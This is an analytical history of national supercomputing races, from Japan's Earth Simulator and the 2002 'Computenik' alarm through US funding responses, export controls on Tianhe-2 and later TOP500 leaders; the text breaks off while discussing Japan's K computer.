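# The Earth Simulator, the "Computenik" alarm of 2002 and later national compute races

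## The Earth Simulator and the size of its lead in 2002

The Earth Simulator was a supercomputer that the Japanese company NEC built for its government to model the climate, the oceans and the solid earth. It started work in Yokohama in March 2002. On 19 April Jack Dongarra reported that it had run the standard speed test almost five times faster than the previous record holder, an IBM machine at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee who helps compile the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, told John Markoff of the *New York Times*, "In some sense we have a Computenik on our hands." The next day David Farber (2002) sent Markoff's report to a mailing list under the heading *Japanese Computer Is World's Fastest, as U.S. "Falls Back"*.

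The nickname "Computenik" came from Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, before the United States had launched one. That shock pushed Washington to fund better science education and supercomputer projects, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Roots of Supercomputing*. Whether 2002 deserved the comparison depends partly on how far behind the United States was, a question with several defensible answers.

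### How the ranking works

Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in floating-point operations per second (flop/s). A floating-point operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A gigaflop/s is a billion flop/s, and a teraflop/s is a trillion. The TOP500 list, which Dongarra and three colleagues had published twice a year since 1993, ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large dense system of linear equations, in which nearly every equation involves nearly every unknown.

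Solving n linear equations takes about 2n³/3 operations. In *It's a Sign, Not a Race*, a set of slides for the US energy department's advisers, Dongarra (2002) reported that the record run solved 1,041,216 equations in 5.8 hours. That took roughly 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, at a rate of 35.86 teraflop/s.

Peak performance is the speed a machine could reach if every processor did useful arithmetic all the time. The Earth Simulator had 5,120 processors with a peak of 8 gigaflop/s each, for a total of 40.96 teraflop/s. Sustained performance is the speed a machine reaches on an actual program. JAMSTEC (2009), the marine science agency that ran the machine, defines efficiency as sustained performance divided by peak performance. The Earth Simulator's efficiency on Linpack was 87.5%.

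Most designs do fairly well on Linpack because the program performs about n³ operations on about n² numbers, which lets a processor reuse each number many times after fetching it from memory. Climate models allow much less reuse, and this explains most of the disagreement about the size of the gap.

### The machine

The Japanese government started the project in 1997 to improve predictions of global change. Tetsuya Sato, the director of the Earth Simulator Center, told an audience in Washington that the decision was largely a response to the emergence of the Kyoto Protocol, the agreement on limiting greenhouse gas emissions (Scott Nance, *Success Of Japan's Earth Simulator To Spur Big Changes*, 2002).

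*The Earth Simulator System*, by Habata, Yokokawa and Kitawaki, describes 640 nodes, each with eight vector processors sharing 16 gigabytes of memory. A single-stage crossbar, a switch with a direct path between every pair of nodes, let any two exchange 12.3 gigabytes a second in each direction regardless of traffic between the others. The switch filled 65 cabinets, and the whole machine covered about as much floor as four tennis courts. By Dongarra's figures, it drew about 7 megawatts, compared with 1.2 for the IBM machine it displaced.

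The Earth Simulator's individual processors were no faster than those in NEC's SX-5 of 1998, which had already reached 8 gigaflop/s each. By 2002 NEC had shrunk that processor from 32 chips to one and could put thousands of them in one hall. Dongarra called the processor development "Not Revolutionary".

Estimates of the cost range from about $350 million to $500 million, mainly because they count different things. Akira Sekino, who headed NEC's American supercomputer subsidiary, told Markoff that developing the system cost $350–400 million over five years. The National Academies' *Supercomputing Abroad*, a chapter of a 2005 review of the field, gives a figure of about $500 million, including the special building. TOP500 puts the whole project at 60 billion yen, which was a little under $500 million at 2002 exchange rates. According to the same chapter, the United States was spending more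 than this on its weapons-simulation computers but spread the money over several machines.

### Vector processors and commodity clusters

A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which helps only if memory can supply the numbers fast enough. Climate models suit it well because they divide the atmosphere and the ocean into a grid and repeat the same calculations at every point, so they move a lot of data and do little arithmetic on each item.

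Dongarra's slides show how the two kinds of design differed in memory bandwidth. A processor of NEC's SX-6, the commercial relative of the Earth Simulator, could fetch 32 gigabytes a second for a peak of 8 gigaflop/s, or 4 bytes per operation. In an IBM server of the time, sixteen processors with a combined peak of 83.2 gigaflop/s shared 12 gigabytes a second, or about 0.14 bytes per operation, a 28-fold difference. Before choosing a design, the Earth Simulator's planners had seen the consequences in how an American climate model, CCM2, ran on existing machines. It reached 1–7% of peak on parallel computers with ordinary microprocessors and about 30% on those with vector processors.

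American laboratories had given up vector machines mainly because of cost. Computer makers could spread the expense of a mass-market chip over millions of buyers, and a commodity cluster (a supercomputer assembled from many such chips) offered a lot of peak speed per dollar. The largest American machines belonged to ASCI, the energy department's programme for simulating ageing nuclear weapons without test explosions. James Decker of the department's Office of Science told Nance that these machines were "quite efficient" on some problems. Vector machines were also weak at work that does not come in long rows. On a small Linpack problem of 100 equations, a Pentium 4 desktop chip slightly outran an SX-6 processor, at 1.19 against 1.16 gigaflop/s. With 1,000 equations, the SX-6 was three times faster. In a note added to Markoff's article, Farber, who had led an early project on networked computers,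 argued that large numbers of small linked machines might still win in the long run.

### How far behind?

The Earth Simulator reached 35.86 teraflop/s on Linpack, compared with 7.23 for ASCI White, the IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that had led the previous three TOP500 lists. TOP500 (2002) called this fivefold leap unparalleled in its history. The Earth Simulator's theoretical peak speed was only 3.3 times that of ASCI White, which lost more of its peak speed on the test.

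The gap was wider on climate work. Habata and colleagues reported 26.58 teraflop/s on a global atmospheric model, 64.9% of peak. The National Academies found the Earth Simulator 5 to 25 times faster than large American systems on components of the climate models used at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado. The highest estimate, a 40- to 50-fold increase in capability, came from *Advanced Scientific Computing Initiative* (2002), a memo that the energy department's Advanced Scientific Computing Research Advisory Committee wrote five weeks after the *Times* report. The committee expected the Japanese project to simulate climate at a resolution of 10–30 kilometres, while American models worked at about 100.

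The committee did not explain how it derived its figure, but a rough reconstruction suggests that it is compatible with the lower range. According to the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), NCAR's programs ran at 5.7% of peak on a large IBM system with the same family of processor as ASCI White. At that rate ASCI White would have delivered about 0.7 teraflop/s on climate work. The Earth Simulator's record of 26.58 teraflop/s is 38 times as much. Its average program, at 30% of peak, would have run 17 or 18 times as fast as on ASCI White, which is within the range of 5 to 25. Both numbers somewhat favour the Japanese machine. The project's own staff had developed the atmospheric model used for the record, and the average is high partly because the centre turned away users who could not show, on a small part of the machine, that their programs ran efficiently.

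The Earth Simulator alone supplied about a sixth of the computing power on the June 2002 list. Markoff equated it with the 20 fastest American computers combined; by October Dongarra said it exceeded the top 15, presumably because newer machines had joined the list. The energy department's listed computers totalled 27.5 teraflop/s, and the Defense Department's brought the total to 37.2, about the same as the Earth Simulator. The three centres that the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded for American university researchers had 7.5 teraflop/s between them.

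Japan had the fastest computer in the world, but the United States led in total installed performance. Computers in the United States supplied 51% of the 293 teraflop/s on the November 2002 list, according to TOP500 (2002), or about 149 teraflop/s. This was about four times the performance of the Earth Simulator. Japan ranked third, behind the United States and Europe. American manufacturers had produced 91% of the systems on the list.

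| Yardstick | Earth Simulator | American comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 40.96 teraflop/s | ASCI White, 12.29 | 3.3 |
| Linpack, June 2002 | 35.86 teraflop/s | ASCI White, 7.23 | 5.0 |
| Parts of NCAR's climate models | – | Large US systems | 5–25 |
| Climate capability, advisers' estimate | – | Most advanced US machines | 40–50 |
| Linpack, national total, November 2002 | 35.86 teraflop/s | All listed US computers, about 149 | 0.24 |

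Some quoted figures match none of these measures. Raymond Orbach, the director of the energy department's Office of Science, said that the Earth Simulator had more than 20 times the power of the fastest American civilian supercomputer. But an academic machine in Pittsburgh, installed in 2001, ran Linpack at 4.46 teraflop/s, an eighth of the Earth Simulator's speed. Orbach may have been comparing speeds on scientific programs, where a ratio of 20 is plausible.

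The right measure of the lead depends on the job. A weather forecaster who wants a hundred slightly different runs can give each to a modest cluster, so the country's total computing power is a fair measure. A climate scientist usually wants a few scenarios simulated over a very long period. The National Research Council judged that commodity systems could not finish even one such scenario in a reasonable time, so the roughly 149 teraflop/s spread across the United States were of little help. For that scientist, the gap was between 5 and 50 times. For a weapons laboratory whose programs already ran well on clusters, it was much smaller and was closing. Route Fifty's *U.S. gains in supercomputing but loses top spot* (2002) reported in June that Los Alamos was already building a machine with a planned peak of roughly 30 teraflop/s. A year later that machine, ASCI Q, ran Linpack at 13.88 teraflop/s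 (TOP500, 2003), which reduced the Earth Simulator's lead on that benchmark to 2.6 times.

### What was surprising

The project was public from the start. Bill Buzbee, the head of NCAR's computing division, described it in a November 1997 paper that appears in the National Research Council's *Capacity of U.S. Climate Modeling to Support Climate Change Assessment Activities* (1998). He gave its launch date (April 1997), its budget (about $400 million over five years) and its goal of sustaining at least one teraflop/s by 2001. The Advanced Scientific Computing Research Advisory Committee told the energy department that the project "was not news".

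The Earth Simulator was also not the first Japanese machine to top the list. Fujitsu's Numerical Wind Tunnel had led in 1993 and Hitachi's CP-PACS in 1996. CBS News' *World's Fastest Computer* wrongly reported in November 2002 that no supercomputer outside the United States had led before.

The Earth Simulator reached 87% of peak within about seven weeks of being switched on. The advisers wrote that this surprised even the project's own researchers. *The Current Status of the Earth Simulator* reports that this first run, in April, achieved 35.6 teraflop/s on 5,104 processors, two nodes short of the full machine, and that the official figure of 35.86 teraflop/s followed in May.

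The machine also far exceeded the goal that Buzbee had relayed. An average program ran at about 12 teraflop/s, or 30% of peak, so an American planner who had read "one or more teraflop/s" as little more than one would have underestimated it by a factor of ten. The jump in speed was also larger than any earlier one in Dongarra's table of yearly leaders, where the biggest previous improvement from one year to the next was 3.6-fold, in 1997.

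### The machines American climate scientists could not buy

The United States was partly responsible for its gap in climate computing. In March 1995 the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, which runs NCAR for the NSF, invited 14 vendors, 12 of them American, to compete for a computer contract worth about $35 million over five years. In May 1996 an American integrator won with an offer of four NEC SX-4 vector machines. Cray Research, the American company that had pioneered vector supercomputers, lost and filed a complaint accusing NEC of "dumping", or selling abroad below fair value.

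Buzbee later explained the choice to the US International Trade Commission. One SX-4 sustained about 13 gigaflop/s on NCAR's climate model, and the tender required 5. Cray could demonstrate only one of the eight machines it had offered, about a tenth of the promised capacity. It had to run the test on an older model because its newer T90 had memory problems. This is the buyer's account, and the price looked remarkable to outsiders. In Nextgov's *Cray alleges dumping following $35M award to NEC* (1996), the analyst Jeff Liebl said he did not know whether it was dumping, "but it is one hell of a deal for NCAR". NEC's defenders replied that the machine was better value, and cited a NASA benchmark in which the SX-4 gave three times the performance per dollar of Cray's T90.

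The purchase never went through. In a *Press Statement*, NSF director Neal Lane (1996) said the foundation should not approve it until the trade agencies had settled the matter, though he acknowledged that NCAR needed state-of-the-art equipment. The Japanese manufacturers declined to take part in the Commerce Department's investigation. Under its rules, the department could then draw an adverse inference and use the margins in Cray's petition, as it explained in the Federal Register (1997). The resulting order, published in the Federal Register that October, set duties of 454% for NEC, 173.08% for Fujitsu and 313.54% for everyone else. These duties closed the American market, but they are poor evidence of what an SX-4 cost to make. The Trade Commission found that the imports threatened to injure the American industry but had not yet done so, according to the Court of International Trade's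 *NEC Corp. v. United States* (1999).

The effect on NCAR was immediate. Its best computer sustained 5 gigaflop/s on a single program, while Buzbee listed a Canadian centre with NEC machines at 40–50 gigaflop/s and the European weather centre, with Fujitsu machines, at 80–100 gigaflop/s. The National Research Council found that NCAR could not upgrade for almost two years, and then lost more time rewriting its models for commodity machines. In November 2002 NCAR's IBM cluster was the tenth-fastest computer in the world on the Linpack benchmark, at 3.16 teraflop/s. NCAR's programs reached 4.5% of peak speed on a large system of that type, and at that rate the cluster would have given its climate scientists less than 0.3 teraflop/s.

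The duties explain very little of the 2002 Linpack ratio, since the weapons laboratories had chosen clusters for their own reasons. The blocked order would not have given NCAR anything like an Earth Simulator either, because its four SX-4s came to roughly 80 gigaflop/s. But NCAR's scientists had written their models for vector machines and, without the duties, could have moved them from one NEC generation to the next, as their colleagues in other countries were free to do. The duties led fairly directly to the years NCAR spent converting its models and to their low efficiency afterward.

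The Commerce Department revoked the antidumping duties in May 2001 at Cray's request, as La Rocque and Odessey (2001) reported in *Commerce Revokes Antidumping Order on Japanese Supercomputers*. Cray had by then agreed to distribute NEC's vector machines in North America. When the National Research Council reviewed the episode, Cray had not yet sold an SX-6 in the United States.

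## How the United States responded, and what the response achieved

The energy department's Office of Science, the government's main funder of basic research in the physical sciences, reacted first. On 2 May 2002 its director, Raymond Orbach, asked a committee of outside advisers for a quick response to the Earth Simulator. The committee had just finished a draft review of the office's computing centres. It held the review back and, on 15 and 16 May, brought officials and laboratory scientists to Crystal City, Virginia, for an "Earth Simulator Rapid Response Meeting". *Earth Simulator Rapid Response* (Corones 2002) lists 36 participants. Judging by their affiliations, 28 worked for the energy department or its laboratories, which stood to receive most of any new money.

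On 29 May, the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee sent Orbach a memo calling for a major initiative, but did not name a sum. It also advised against picking a computer architecture at the outset, which it thought would be "distracting and divisive". Two days later, in the delayed review, the committee told the office to plan for about $150 million a year in extra funding (Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee, 2002).

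The committee wanted new money because it thought the existing programme had too little to redirect. Computing research received about 5% of the Office of Science's budget, while the NSF and the nuclear weapons agency each spent about 10% of theirs on computing. An extra $150 million would have nearly doubled the office's computing-research budget, which was about $167 million in fiscal 2003 (the year that began in October 2002).

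The review's main text, based on evidence gathered in 2001, rated all four of the office's facilities among the best of their kind in the world. Its appendix on the May meeting warned that the country could lose its leadership in computational science, and that the best students would avoid a "second class science enterprise". The meeting's participants saw no technical obstacle to catching up, and thought American manufacturers could match or exceed the Earth Simulator with government backing.

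### Competing designs and the Livermore contracts

By October 2002 two of the department's laboratories, Lawrence Berkeley and Argonne, had worked out a proposal with IBM. NERSC's *Creating Science-Driven Computer Architecture* (2002), from the department's computing centre at Berkeley, compares the cost of three designs per unit of peak speed:

- Vector machines built from custom parts were the most expensive. The department had already announced that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee would evaluate a test version of one, Cray's X1.
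- "Blue Planet" would cost half as much. It would use commercial IBM microprocessors that scientists could program like a vector machine. The laboratories promised 160 teraflop/s in 2005, with twice the Earth Simulator's sustained capability at half its cost.
- IBM's BlueGene design would cost a quarter as much. It used very large numbers of small chips, each combining several of a computer's functions. The laboratories called it the best long-term bet but acknowledged that nobody had yet shown it to suit science in general.

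The Energy Department never built Blue Planet. Its weapons programme made the largest purchases. In November 2002, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced two IBM contracts for Lawrence Livermore, together worth up to about $290 million.

Route Fifty's *High-end system buys boost labs* presented the contracts as part of a plan to retake the lead, but the two machines were meant for different work. ASCI Purple, with a planned peak of 100 teraflop/s and 50 terabytes of memory, would run full three-dimensional simulations of nuclear weapons. BlueGene/L, with a planned peak of 360 teraflop/s but only 16 terabytes of memory, would be used to study particular aspects of how weapons age, such as the strength of their materials. Its memory per teraflop/s of peak speed would be less than a fifth of the Earth Simulator's.

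### The task force, the hearing and the 2004 act

In March 2003, the White House set up the High-End Computing Revitalization Task Force (2004) to draw up a research roadmap, a plan for giving agencies better access to large machines, and proposals for buying them more sensibly. Coordination was a problem. Eleven agencies and offices had requested a total of $846.5 million for high-end computing research in fiscal 2003, according to the charter for the House Science Committee's July 2003 hearing, *Supercomputing* (2003).

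According to the hearing charter, the administration's fiscal 2004 budget, the first it prepared after the Earth Simulator's record, requested about $173.5 million for the Office of Science's computing research. This was an increase of only about $6 million from the year before, compared with the $150 million the advisers had recommended. A week before the hearing, a House appropriations subcommittee raised the figure to $213.5 million.

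Sherwood Boehlert, the Science Committee's Republican chairman, told the hearing that the country was "not at a point of crisis", since Americans still made and used most of the world's supercomputers. He worried instead about "lethargy" and fragmented policy. Nextgov's *U.S. lags in supercomputing, experts say* (2003) reported that the United States had fallen significantly behind Japan.

The most concrete complaint came from Vincent Scarafino, who ran large-scale computing at Ford. He said the company's capability had not advanced since the mid-1990s. For some applications, an old Cray T90 vector machine still outperformed everything else Ford could use, according to the summary in *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on U.S. Leadership in Supercomputing* (2003).

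Orbach told the committee that his office was partly to blame, because it had cut its large computers "up in little pieces" and left no room for very large calculations. He announced INCITE, a programme that would reserve 10% of the Berkeley centre's main computer, or 4.5 million processor-hours, for perhaps four or five major problems. Scientists from anywhere in the world could apply. One of the Earth Simulator's advantages was that it devoted a big machine to a few problems, and INCITE addressed this without new hardware.

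The task force's plan appeared in May 2004 as the National Science and Technology Council's *Federal Plan for High-End Computing*. The administration had meant it to guide the agencies' budget requests for fiscal 2005, but the president had sent that budget to Congress in February, so only earlier drafts of the plan could have influenced it. The task force called the 1990s policy of building supercomputers from commercial parts sensible for its time, but said it now had evidence that some nationally important applications needed an alternative. It recommended 10 to 15 years of coordinated research and predicted that the current programme would not preserve American leadership.

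In June 2004, the House Science Committee approved two supercomputing bills (Congressional Research Service, 2004). One dealt with federal policy as a whole. The other authorised the research that the energy department would need to do its part, as Representative Judy Biggert explained in the Congressional Record (2004). This second bill became law on 30 November 2004 as *Public Law 108–423* (U.S. Congress, 2004).

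The act authorised $50 million for fiscal 2005, $55 million for 2006 and $60 million for 2007. An earlier Senate bill would have authorised $150 million and $155 million for the first two years, close to what the advisers had wanted. Even the smaller sums were only permission to spend, since Congress provides the money in separate appropriations.

Funding grew slowly. The Office of Science's computing-research budget was roughly $150 million in fiscal 2002, $167 million in 2003, $200 million in 2004, $230 million in both 2005 and 2006, $280 million in 2007 and $350 million in 2008. The annual increase over 2002 did not reach the $150 million that the advisers had requested "for the near term" until fiscal 2008, six years after they asked. By then the administration had a broader reason to spend, because President George W. Bush had launched the American Competitiveness Initiative in January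 2006 with the aim of doubling federal funding for the physical sciences over ten years.

### What leadership meant

Much of the argument for more money was that the United States had lost, or was about to lose, its leadership. The DOE Office of Science's *Reasserting US leadership in scientific computation* warned that the Earth Simulator would put American scientists at a 10- to 100-fold disadvantage to their Japanese colleagues, and offered to "restore U.S. pre-eminence". Corones told the advisers in October 2002 that leadership was the core issue and that, with enough resources, the department could "win, and dominate this space".

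At the same meeting Dongarra, whose "Computenik" remark had helped start the alarm, titled his talk "It's a Sign, Not a Race". He thought that American machines had become poorly suited to many important problems and that a faster machine alone would not fix this. He asked for a ten-year plan covering several generations of computers, so that each design could draw on experience with the last, together with research on software and algorithms. He feared a five-year project "with a new focus every year".

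Dongarra had reasons to doubt that the alarm would produce such a plan. A government panel had made much the same recommendations in 1982. In 1999 the president's information technology advisers had proposed a roadmap to a petaflop/s (a thousand teraflop/s) by 2010, and no agency took it up. He also asked whether the department was relabelling SciDAC, its existing programme for scientific software, as its response to the Earth Simulator. SciDAC had about $60 million a year, compared with $250 million in its original plan.

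In *Advancing High End Computing* (2003), Rogers and Bozeman, two public policy researchers at Georgia Tech, reported a similar complaint from a supercomputing researcher, who said that a federal programme in the 1990s had ended up "repainting" money that agencies already had. They distinguished leadership as status, or being seen to win a race, from the ability to get results in security, commerce and science. One machine's rank was a poor measure of that ability. American companies still held about two-thirds of the world supercomputer market.

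Rogers and Bozeman also explained why officials use the word "crisis". In science policy, people fear that a country which falls behind will not be able to catch up quickly by spending more, and they readily connect that fear with national prestige and security. Officials can therefore win funding by declaring a crisis, whether or not it is real. Their example was Sputnik, which transformed American higher education although the satellite had little military importance. Rogers and Bozeman thought supercomputing was especially open to this kind of argument because defence and many separate sciences depended on it.

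IBM's Center for The Business of Government commissioned and published the study, and an IBM executive co-signed the foreword. IBM sold many of the commodity-based machines that critics were blaming for the gap, so the conclusion that the United States need not build a special machine to beat Japan's suited its commercial interests. The study was not simply a defence of IBM, though, since Rogers and Bozeman urged the government to fund alternative designs and reported that several potential interviewees feared damaging their relations with vendors.

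Their distinction does not show that the alarm was unfounded, either. Ford relied on an old Cray, and NCAR's climate programs ran slowly. Both problems limited results and would have mattered even if the Earth Simulator had never topped a list.

The National Research Council took a similar view in 2005. It believed that the United States could have built an equally capable machine with a similar investment at the same time, and did not regard Japan's first place as a compelling sign of lost technological leadership. But it worried that the country was investing too little to be able to build such a machine in future. Custom processors with fast access to memory had too few buyers to survive without government support. Two of the three Japanese companies that had made them had already stopped, and Cray was the only American manufacturer left.

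The council blamed unstable funding and uncertain policy for lost opportunities in research and industry. It estimated that research projects on supercomputing technology needed about $140 million a year, not counting software for particular applications (National Research Council). The advisers' 2002 figure of $150 million was close to this, but it was for one office and included buying machines, while the council's estimate was for research across the government.

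### Did the shock cause the revival?

BlueGene/L took first place on the TOP500 list in November 2004, a few weeks before the supercomputing act became law. It ran Linpack at 70.72 teraflop/s, almost twice the Earth Simulator's speed, although IBM had assembled only a quarter of the machine. NASA's Columbia, which the American company SGI built from commercial Intel processors, came second, and the Earth Simulator fell to third. A year later the complete BlueGene/L reached 280.6 teraflop/s.

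BlueGene/L beat the Earth Simulator with almost the opposite design. The finished machine had about 131,000 low-power processors, each with roughly a third of the peak speed of one of the Earth Simulator's 5,120.

The sequence of events, an alarm followed by a recovery two and a half years later, makes it tempting to credit the alarm. The origins of the programmes suggest otherwise:

| Programme | Origin | Development after April 2002 |
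|---|---|---|
| ASCI weapons computers | 1990s plan to reach 100 teraflop/s | Purple contract, November 2002 |
| BlueGene | IBM project announced in December 1999; Livermore joined in November 2001 | BlueGene/L contract, November 2002; first place, November 2004 |
| DARPA's productivity programme | Under way by May 2002 | Three companies chosen for the second phase, July 2003 |
| SciDAC | 2001 | Continued at about $60 million a year |
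| INCITE | New in 2003 | Large blocks of time for a few projects |
| Federal task force | New in March 2003 | Plan published in May 2004 |
| Oak Ridge "leadership" computing | New in May 2004 | Successive Cray machines from 2005 |
| Energy department act | New in 2004 | $165 million authorised over three years |

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted a new generation of supercomputers that would be easier to use productively. In May 2002 the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee described this work as "recently initiated" and said the systems were due in 2008. According to the House Science Committee, the target had moved to 2009 to 2010 by July 2003, so the alarm does not appear to have sped up the work.

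The United States would almost certainly have regained first place without the alarm. The advisers themselves noted in May 2002 that the weapons laboratories already planned for 2004 a machine with the Earth Simulator's peak speed. Dongarra expected the Japanese machine to lead only until a weapons computer of 60–100 teraflop/s arrived. ASCI Purple was such a computer, running Linpack at about 63 teraflop/s in 2005. Without BlueGene/L and Columbia, the Earth Simulator might have stayed in first place for about another year.

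The alarm may still have made the Livermore contracts larger or easier to get approved. No public evidence shows whether it did, and Abraham had a strong incentive to present the machines as an answer to Japan even though his department already wanted them.

The case for the alarm's influence is stronger in civilian computing, where most of the new programmes were. In May 2004 the Department of Energy chose Oak Ridge to build a "leadership" computer for open science, with $25 million in the first year. The advisers had asked for this kind of focused civilian facility. Oak Ridge began with Cray's vector X1, but its main machine from 2005, Jaguar, used ordinary AMD processors. Jaguar exceeded a petaflop/s on Linpack in November 2008 and took first place on the TOP500 list a year later. The weapons programme's Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, had passed a petaflop/s in June 2008, two years ahead of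 the 2010 target, which no agency had adopted.

### What climate science gained

Climate scientists waited longer than the weapons laboratories for a comparable machine. BlueGene/L belonged to a weapons laboratory and had little memory for its speed. The average program on the Earth Simulator sustained about 12 teraflop/s. Typical scientific programs on American supercomputers used only 5–10% of peak, according to NERSC, so an American machine would have needed a peak of 120–240 teraflop/s to match that. Jaguar reached 119 teraflop/s in 2007 and 263 in 2008. By this rough estimate, American climate scientists got access to an equivalent machine three or four years after the United States regained first place, and they had to share it with many other fields.

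The effect on climate research was smaller than the gap in computing power. Halving the spacing of a climate model's grid takes about eight times as much computing, because the model has four times as many columns of air and needs time steps half as long. A 50-fold advantage in computing power therefore allows a grid about 3.7 times finer, with a spacing of roughly 27 kilometres instead of 100. This is consistent with the 10–30 kilometres that the advisers had expected from Japan.

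Japanese scientists ran a model of the global atmosphere with a 20-kilometre grid on the Earth Simulator. Models that also include a full ocean have to simulate centuries, so their grids were coarser. The finest such model that Japan contributed to the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had an atmospheric grid of about 120 kilometres, compared with about 150 kilometres for the model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). Some of the NCAR model's simulations for that report ran on the Earth Simulator.

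## Later changes at the top of the list, from Tianhe-1A to LineShine

American machines held first place on the TOP500 list for six years after BlueGene/L took it in November 2004. Since then four Chinese and two Japanese computers have led the list. Two of the six, Japan's K computer and China's Sunway TaihuLight, displaced Chinese machines, so they led the fastest American machine by more than they led the previous number one.

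| Machine | First led | Country | Linpack speed relative to previous leader | Relative to best US machine | Origin of main chips | US response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator | June 2002 | Japan | 5.0 | 5.0 | Japan | Reviews, a small act, a civilian computing programme |
| Tianhe-1A | Nov. 2010 | China | 1.5 | 1.5 | United States | "Sputnik" speeches, request for exascale money |
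| K computer | June 2011 | Japan | 3.2 | 4.6 | Japan | No specific measure known |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | China | 1.9 | 1.9 | United States | Refusal of Intel chips for its upgrade |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | China | 2.7 | 5.3 | China | Official warning, earlier exascale target |
| Fugaku | June 2020 | Japan | 2.8 | 2.8 | Japanese design, made in Taiwan | No specific measure known |
| LineShine | June 2026 | China | 1.2 | 1.2 | Chinese design, maker undisclosed | No specific measure known |

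### Tianhe-1A and the "arms race" warning

China's National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-1A for a computing centre in Tianjin. It ran Linpack at 2.57 petaflop/s, compared with 1.76 for Jaguar, the Oak Ridge machine it displaced. Most of its speed came from American chips, about 14,000 Intel processors and 7,000 Nvidia graphics processors. The main Chinese contribution was the network that joined them.

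This lead was far smaller than the Earth Simulator's, but the Sputnik comparisons came from people of higher rank. In November 2010 Energy Secretary Steven Chu included Tianhe-1A in a list of Chinese advances that might amount to a new "Sputnik moment". In January 2011 President Barack Obama used the same phrase in his annual address to Congress and mentioned that China now had the world's fastest computer. Both men were arguing for research and clean energy in general, with supercomputing as one example among several.

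Between the two speeches, in December 2010, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology accepted in *Designing a Digital Future* that falling far behind on benchmarks that mattered in practice would be imprudent. But it thought an "arms race" for the highest flop/s count would be expensive and could take money from the basic research that might let the United States leap ahead later. The council also noted how much progress comes from better algorithms. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 in that speedup, and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

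The administration asked for about $126 million in its next budget towards exascale computing, meaning machines that reach an exaflop/s, or a thousand petaflop/s. The energy department had been working on the idea since a series of workshops in 2007, so Tianhe-1A was a further argument for an existing plan. Funding grew slowly, with the Office of Science's computing-research budget rising from roughly $390 million in fiscal 2010 to $480 million in 2014.

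### Tianhe-2 and the chips Intel could not sell

Tianhe-2, from the same university, took first place in June 2013 at 33.86 petaflop/s, almost twice the speed of Oak Ridge's Titan. It used 32,000 Intel processors and 48,000 Intel accelerators (extra chips that do most of the arithmetic). Its owners planned to raise its peak speed from 55 to about 100 petaflop/s with newer Intel parts.

In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel it would need an export licence for these parts. Intel applied, and the department refused. In February 2015 the department also put the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. It said it believed Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 were being used in "nuclear explosive activities". The refusal became public in April.

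Fourteen months later Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, ran Linpack at 93 petaflop/s on Chinese-designed processors. Much of the press treated the machine as the result of the American refusal and said China had learned to do without the supply that Washington had cut off.

This is hard to believe, at least in its simple form, because designing a new processor and building 40,960 of them takes several years, and less than two years passed between the Commerce Department's letter to Intel and TaihuLight's debut. An earlier machine from the same family, Sunway BlueLight, had reached fourteenth place in November 2011 with Chinese processors. TaihuLight also came from a different organisation, which had not been waiting for Intel's chips.

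The refusal clearly did delay the upgrade of Tianhe-2. In July 2015 Lu Yutong, one of the machine's senior designers, presented a plan to replace the missing Intel accelerators with Chinese ones. The upgraded machine appeared on the list in June 2018 at 61.4 petaflop/s, about three years later than first planned. The refusal also created a customer for a Chinese accelerator that might otherwise have had none. It may also have brought more money to Chinese chip design in general, which would be a better argument that the refusal backfired but is much harder to check.

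China would probably have led the list with or without the Intel upgrade to Tianhe-2. Tianhe-2 reached 62% of its peak speed on Linpack. At the same efficiency, the upgraded machine would have run the test at about 62 petaflop/s, well ahead of any American machine in 2015 but behind China's TaihuLight in 2016.

TaihuLight was also weaker than its rank suggested. HPCG, a second benchmark that Dongarra helped design, solves a system of equations in which each unknown is connected to only a few others. Its speed, like a climate model's, depends heavily on how fast memory can supply numbers. Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) lists TaihuLight's HPCG result as 0.37 petaflop/s, or 0.3% of peak.

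### The American exascale programme

In July 2015, three months after the refusal became public, Obama ordered a National Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included an exascale machine. The energy department's Exascale Computing Project followed in 2016 and cost about $1.8 billion over seven years. It paid for software, scientific programs and research by chip makers, while the department bought the machines separately. Its main target was to run a set of scientific programs 50 times faster than the American machines of the early 2010s did. This approach was much closer to the long, balanced plan Dongarra had asked for in 2002 and the science council's 2010 advice than to a contest for first place.

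TaihuLight may have sped up the programme. In September 2016 the energy department and the National Security Agency held a technical meeting about it, much as the Office of Science had done in Crystal City in 2002. The meeting's report warned that the United States would lose its leadership without aggressive action. Around the end of that year the exascale project moved its target for a first machine from 2023 to 2021. Congress then raised the Office of Science's computing-research budget from $647 million in fiscal 2017 to $810 million in 2018. The $163 million increase was slightly more than the advisers had asked for in 2002.

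It is more likely to be a real effect than anything that followed Tianhe-1A. But the exascale project already existed when TaihuLight appeared, and the project's costs would have risen in those years anyway as it moved from planning to development.

The United States regained first place in June 2018 with Summit, which reached 122.3 petaflop/s. The Department of Energy had ordered it for Oak Ridge in November 2014, before TaihuLight appeared, so it was not a response to that machine. As with BlueGene/L, the United States had wanted the computer before it lost first place.

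### Two Japanese leads

The Japanese machines are a useful comparison because they had large leads without the military rivalry. The K computer, which Fujitsu built with its own processors for the RIKEN research institute in Kobe, reached 8.16 petaflop/s in June 2011 and 10.51 that November. By then it was almost six times as fast as Jaguar, still the fastest American machine. That ratio was larger than the one that had alarmed Washington in 2002.

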